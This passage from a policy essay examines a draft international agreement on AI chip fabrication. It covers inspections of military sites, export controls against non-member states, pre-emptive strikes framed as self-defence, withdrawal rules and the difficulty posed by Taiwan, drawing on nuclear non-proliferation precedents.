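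Military sites would remain a problem. For data centres, Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, and a similar rule could work for declared military fabs. But exempting undeclared military sites would be risky, because a cheater could then shield a secret fab from inspection by putting it on a military base. States may accept stronger inspection powers only after a scare, since Baker finds that governments strengthened nuclear inspections because Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a bomb.

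### States outside the agreement

An agreement on fabs would not need every country to join at first. Most countries can't build an advanced fab without foreign machines, which members could refuse to sell them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally not sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell them any other advanced chips. The notes to the related treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It add that members could stop outsiders from renting AI chips over the internet. Access to all of these, under inspection, would be a strong reason to join.

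The sanctions would work less well against a country with its own toolmakers. Of the countries that might stay out, China is the best able to build fabs without help, so an agreement without it would add little to today's export controls. The treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons have survived even though five countries belong to none of them, but some of those countries have built bombs.

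The draft also allows members to attack dangerous AI projects in countries that never signed it. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under the UN Charter, and argue that members may have to attack before the threat is complete. A country that hadn't signed would probably call such an attack aggression, and many others might agree. Members would have a stronger case if they had first offered the country membership and an inspection on the same terms as everyone else.

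A member can also leave. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. A state leaving to build more AI would be unlikely to cooperate. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb, despite the threat of sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but these would not stop a fab from making new chips without the switches.

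The most awkward case is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The draft gives control to the United States and China, but China claims Taiwan and would be reluctant to treat it as a separate member. Taiwan would not want Chinese inspectors in its most valuable factories. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a member, and a neutral agency could do the same for fabs. This is perhaps the best practical argument for creating one instead of relying on the two superpowers to inspect each other.
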